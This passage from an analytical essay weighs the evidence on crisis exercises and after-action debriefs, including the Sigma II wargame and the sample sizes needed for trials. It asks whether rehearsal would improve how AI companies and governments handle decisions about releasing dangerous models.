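A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covers 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average effect is 0.79, which puts the average participant ahead of about 79% of the comparison group. This figure doesn't directly update the earlier one because it includes attitudes and knowledge as well as performance. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for American child welfare agencies, notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training rather than at work.

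Similar evidence supports teamwork training in general. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) combined controlled studies covering 72 training programmes and 8,439 participants, and found medium-sized improvements in both teamwork and team performance.

These findings are a good reason to give the debrief proper time in a crisis exercise. It costs almost nothing compared with flying in a dozen officials, and it is supported by better evidence than any other part of the exercise. But the experiments mostly involved tasks very unlike deciding whether to release a dangerous model. In 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, people performed a simulated task. Teams averaged about five members, debriefs lasted about 18 minutes, and a typical study included about three debriefs. Many studies didn't assign people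 to groups at random.

Debriefs also showed a larger effect when people rated performance subjectively (1.07) than when researchers used objective measures (0.58). Almost all the evidence on crisis exercises consists of people's own ratings, so it could similarly overstate the benefit. The six samples from real work showed an effect of 0.56, so debriefs can help outside a simulator too, at least with tasks that people do repeatedly.

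### Learning from one decision

A hospital team that practises resuscitation learns within minutes whether it did well, and can try again the same afternoon. But a chief executive who delays releasing a model may not learn for a year, if ever, whether the delay prevented a disaster. The next decision will involve a different model, different rivals and perhaps different laws.

Luck makes it harder to judge decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a good decision turns out well 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. After one crisis, a leader who judges the decision by its outcome will be right only 60% of the time. If the leader decided the same way in 25 crises and judged by the majority of outcomes, the verdict would be right about 85% of the time. A surgical team can repeat a procedure 25 times in a few weeks, but no AI company will survive 25 loss-of-control crises.

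Simulated crises can provide the repeated practice that real ones don't, but the feedback comes from the facilitator or the dice. In Intelligence Rising, a good roll can reward players for recklessly deploying an unsafe system. A good debrief can correct for this by examining what the players knew when they decided, but players still can't check their reasoning against real-world feedback, as doctors can with a patient's pulse.

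What people learn may also fade before they need it. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that instructors tend to assume that gains made during training will last and carry over to the job. They rarely see their students afterwards, so they don't find out when they are wrong. Arthur and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have studied how teams lose skills far less than how they gain them. If half the benefit faded every six months, a company with a yearly drill would have only a quarter left just before the next one.

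Senior leaders may still benefit from rehearsal. A strategic crisis involves many ordinary tasks, such as getting the right people on a call, checking whether a report is true and making sure that an order to stop reaches the engineers. Teams can practise these repeatedly and get quick feedback. It is less clear whether rehearsal improves leaders' judgement when they know the facts and still have to choose.

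### Sigma II, when the players were the decision-makers

In September 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Sigma II, a wargame about Vietnam. The players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the heads of the armed forces, who would soon advise the president on the real war. In the game, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up. Instead, the North sent more help to the fighters in the South, and the United States ended up fighting a large ground war.

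The real bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965, and the first American ground combat units landed the same month. The bombing did not break the North's will. The people who decided on the campaign had received a broadly accurate warning from the wargame six months before it began, but they went ahead.

Bundy's advice suggests that a leader can accept a wargame's warning in full and still make the same choice, so the players may have learned something from the game. In a memo to President Johnson in February 1965, Bundy recommended sustained bombing while putting its chance of success between 25% and 75%. He argued that the policy would be worthwhile even if it failed, because people could no longer say that the United States hadn't done all it could.

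The players also had a good reason to discount the result. Officials playing the North had decided how it would respond, and umpires had judged what followed, so someone who believed that Hanoi would give in could call the outcome a guess by colleagues. Historians remember Sigma II partly because that guess was right, and they have less reason to write about wargames whose warnings were false. So one accurate game can't show that the president should have trusted wargames in general.

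Sigma II matters for AI because many organisers hope to change what leaders do by showing them where a race could end. An exercise may help leaders who don't know that a race is dangerous. But another frightening scenario won't give an alternative to those who already know the danger and believe they must not fall behind. They would need something that changes their options, such as an agreement with the rival that both sides can check.

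### Why 186 organisations would be needed

The clearest test of whether rehearsal improves decisions would be a randomised experiment. Researchers would have a randomly chosen half of a group of organisations rehearse, wait for a crisis, and compare the decisions of the two halves. If, for example, rehearsal raised the share of organisations making a good decision from 50% to 70%, that would be a very large benefit from one day of rehearsal.

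Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The table gives the number of organisations they would need to meet both standards.

| Good decisions without rehearsal | Good decisions with rehearsal | Organisations per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 388 | 776 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 | 186 |
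| 50% | 80% | 39 | 78 |
| 50% | 90% | 20 | 40 |

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If there were six and each faced one comparable crisis a year, collecting 186 decisions would take 31 years. The companies, their leaders and the technology would have changed greatly by then, and repeated decisions by the same company would not be independent evidence.

Even a perfect-looking result from six companies would prove little. Suppose the three that rehearse all make good decisions and the three that don't all make bad ones. If rehearsal had no effect and three of the six were going to decide well regardless, choosing at random which three rehearse would still produce this pattern one time in 20. If rehearsal raised the rate of good decisions from 50% to 70%, the pattern would occur only about 4% of the time (0.7³ × 0.5³).

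Without random assignment, the comparison would be even worse, because companies that volunteer for exercises probably take safety more seriously to begin with and might decide better even if the exercises taught them nothing. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a good decision. If a company delays a model and no disaster follows, some people will say that the delay worked and others that the model was safe all along.

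### Experiments that are possible

Researchers can learn more by studying individual teams instead of whole companies and real disasters. A company has only one chief executive but many teams that would have to detect, report and contain an incident. AI companies, cloud providers, banks and government agencies could together find enough of these teams for a proper trial.

Organisers could have half the teams rehearse an incident and give the others the written plan to study for the same time. About three months later, all the teams would face a surprise drill with a different scenario. Assessors who didn't know which teams had rehearsed would record how long each took to reach someone with authority to stop the model, whether it told the right official, and whether the model stopped. If rehearsal helped as much as debriefs do in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, about 36 teams in each group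 would be enough to detect the effect. If it helped half as much, the organisers would need about 140 in each. In Manchester, people who had taken part in exercises helped those who hadn't, so organisers should also assign whole offices instead of single teams, which would require more teams.

The delay before the drill is important and feasible. Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, randomly assigned 84 people to train on a fire emergency simulator with or without reviews of their performance, and brought them back about 12 weeks later. A trial for AI incident teams could use the same schedule.

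Health services could run a larger trial using exercises they already have to hold. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. If 279 hospitals agreed to have the year of their live exercise chosen at random, 93 would have held one after the first year and 186 would still be waiting. Researchers could then compare the two groups fairly by giving both a surprise drill, and no hospital would miss an exercise it would otherwise have had. The results would come from hospitals, but they would show whether a live exercise adds anything to the yearly tabletop exercise, which AI companies also need to know.

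Testing strategic judgement is harder but possible. Researchers could recruit 186 groups of five managers and officials, have half the groups rehearse one AI crisis, and later give all of them a different one. They would have to decide beforehand how to judge the groups' decisions. Nobody knows the right answer to most AI crises, so it would be better to score behaviour that helps in almost any situation, such as looking for a second explanation or checking a company's claim before acting on it. The trial would need 930 participants, which would be expensive, but a government that already runs national exercises could afford it.

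The cheapest study would track whether organisations fix the problems their exercises reveal. Saunders recommended that the British government ensure there are robust systems for recording the lessons of joint exercises and making any necessary changes. Some organisers have begun to retest old failures. Brian Sims reported in Security Matters magazine that many of the objectives of Exercise Spring Resolve, a later counter-terrorism exercise in London, came from the inquiry's recommendations.

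A government could turn this follow-up into an experiment by randomising findings instead of organisations. All findings from its exercises would go through the usual process, but a random half would also get a named owner and a visit after six months from someone who asks to see the fix working. If the usual process fixes 50% of problems and adding an owner and a visit raises this to 70%, the government would again need 93 findings in each group. Eleven exercises with 17 findings each would be enough, though it would need somewhat more if problems from the same exercise tend to be fixed or left unfixed together. Dangerous problems, like an overloaded duty officer, should all get the visit instead of being randomised.
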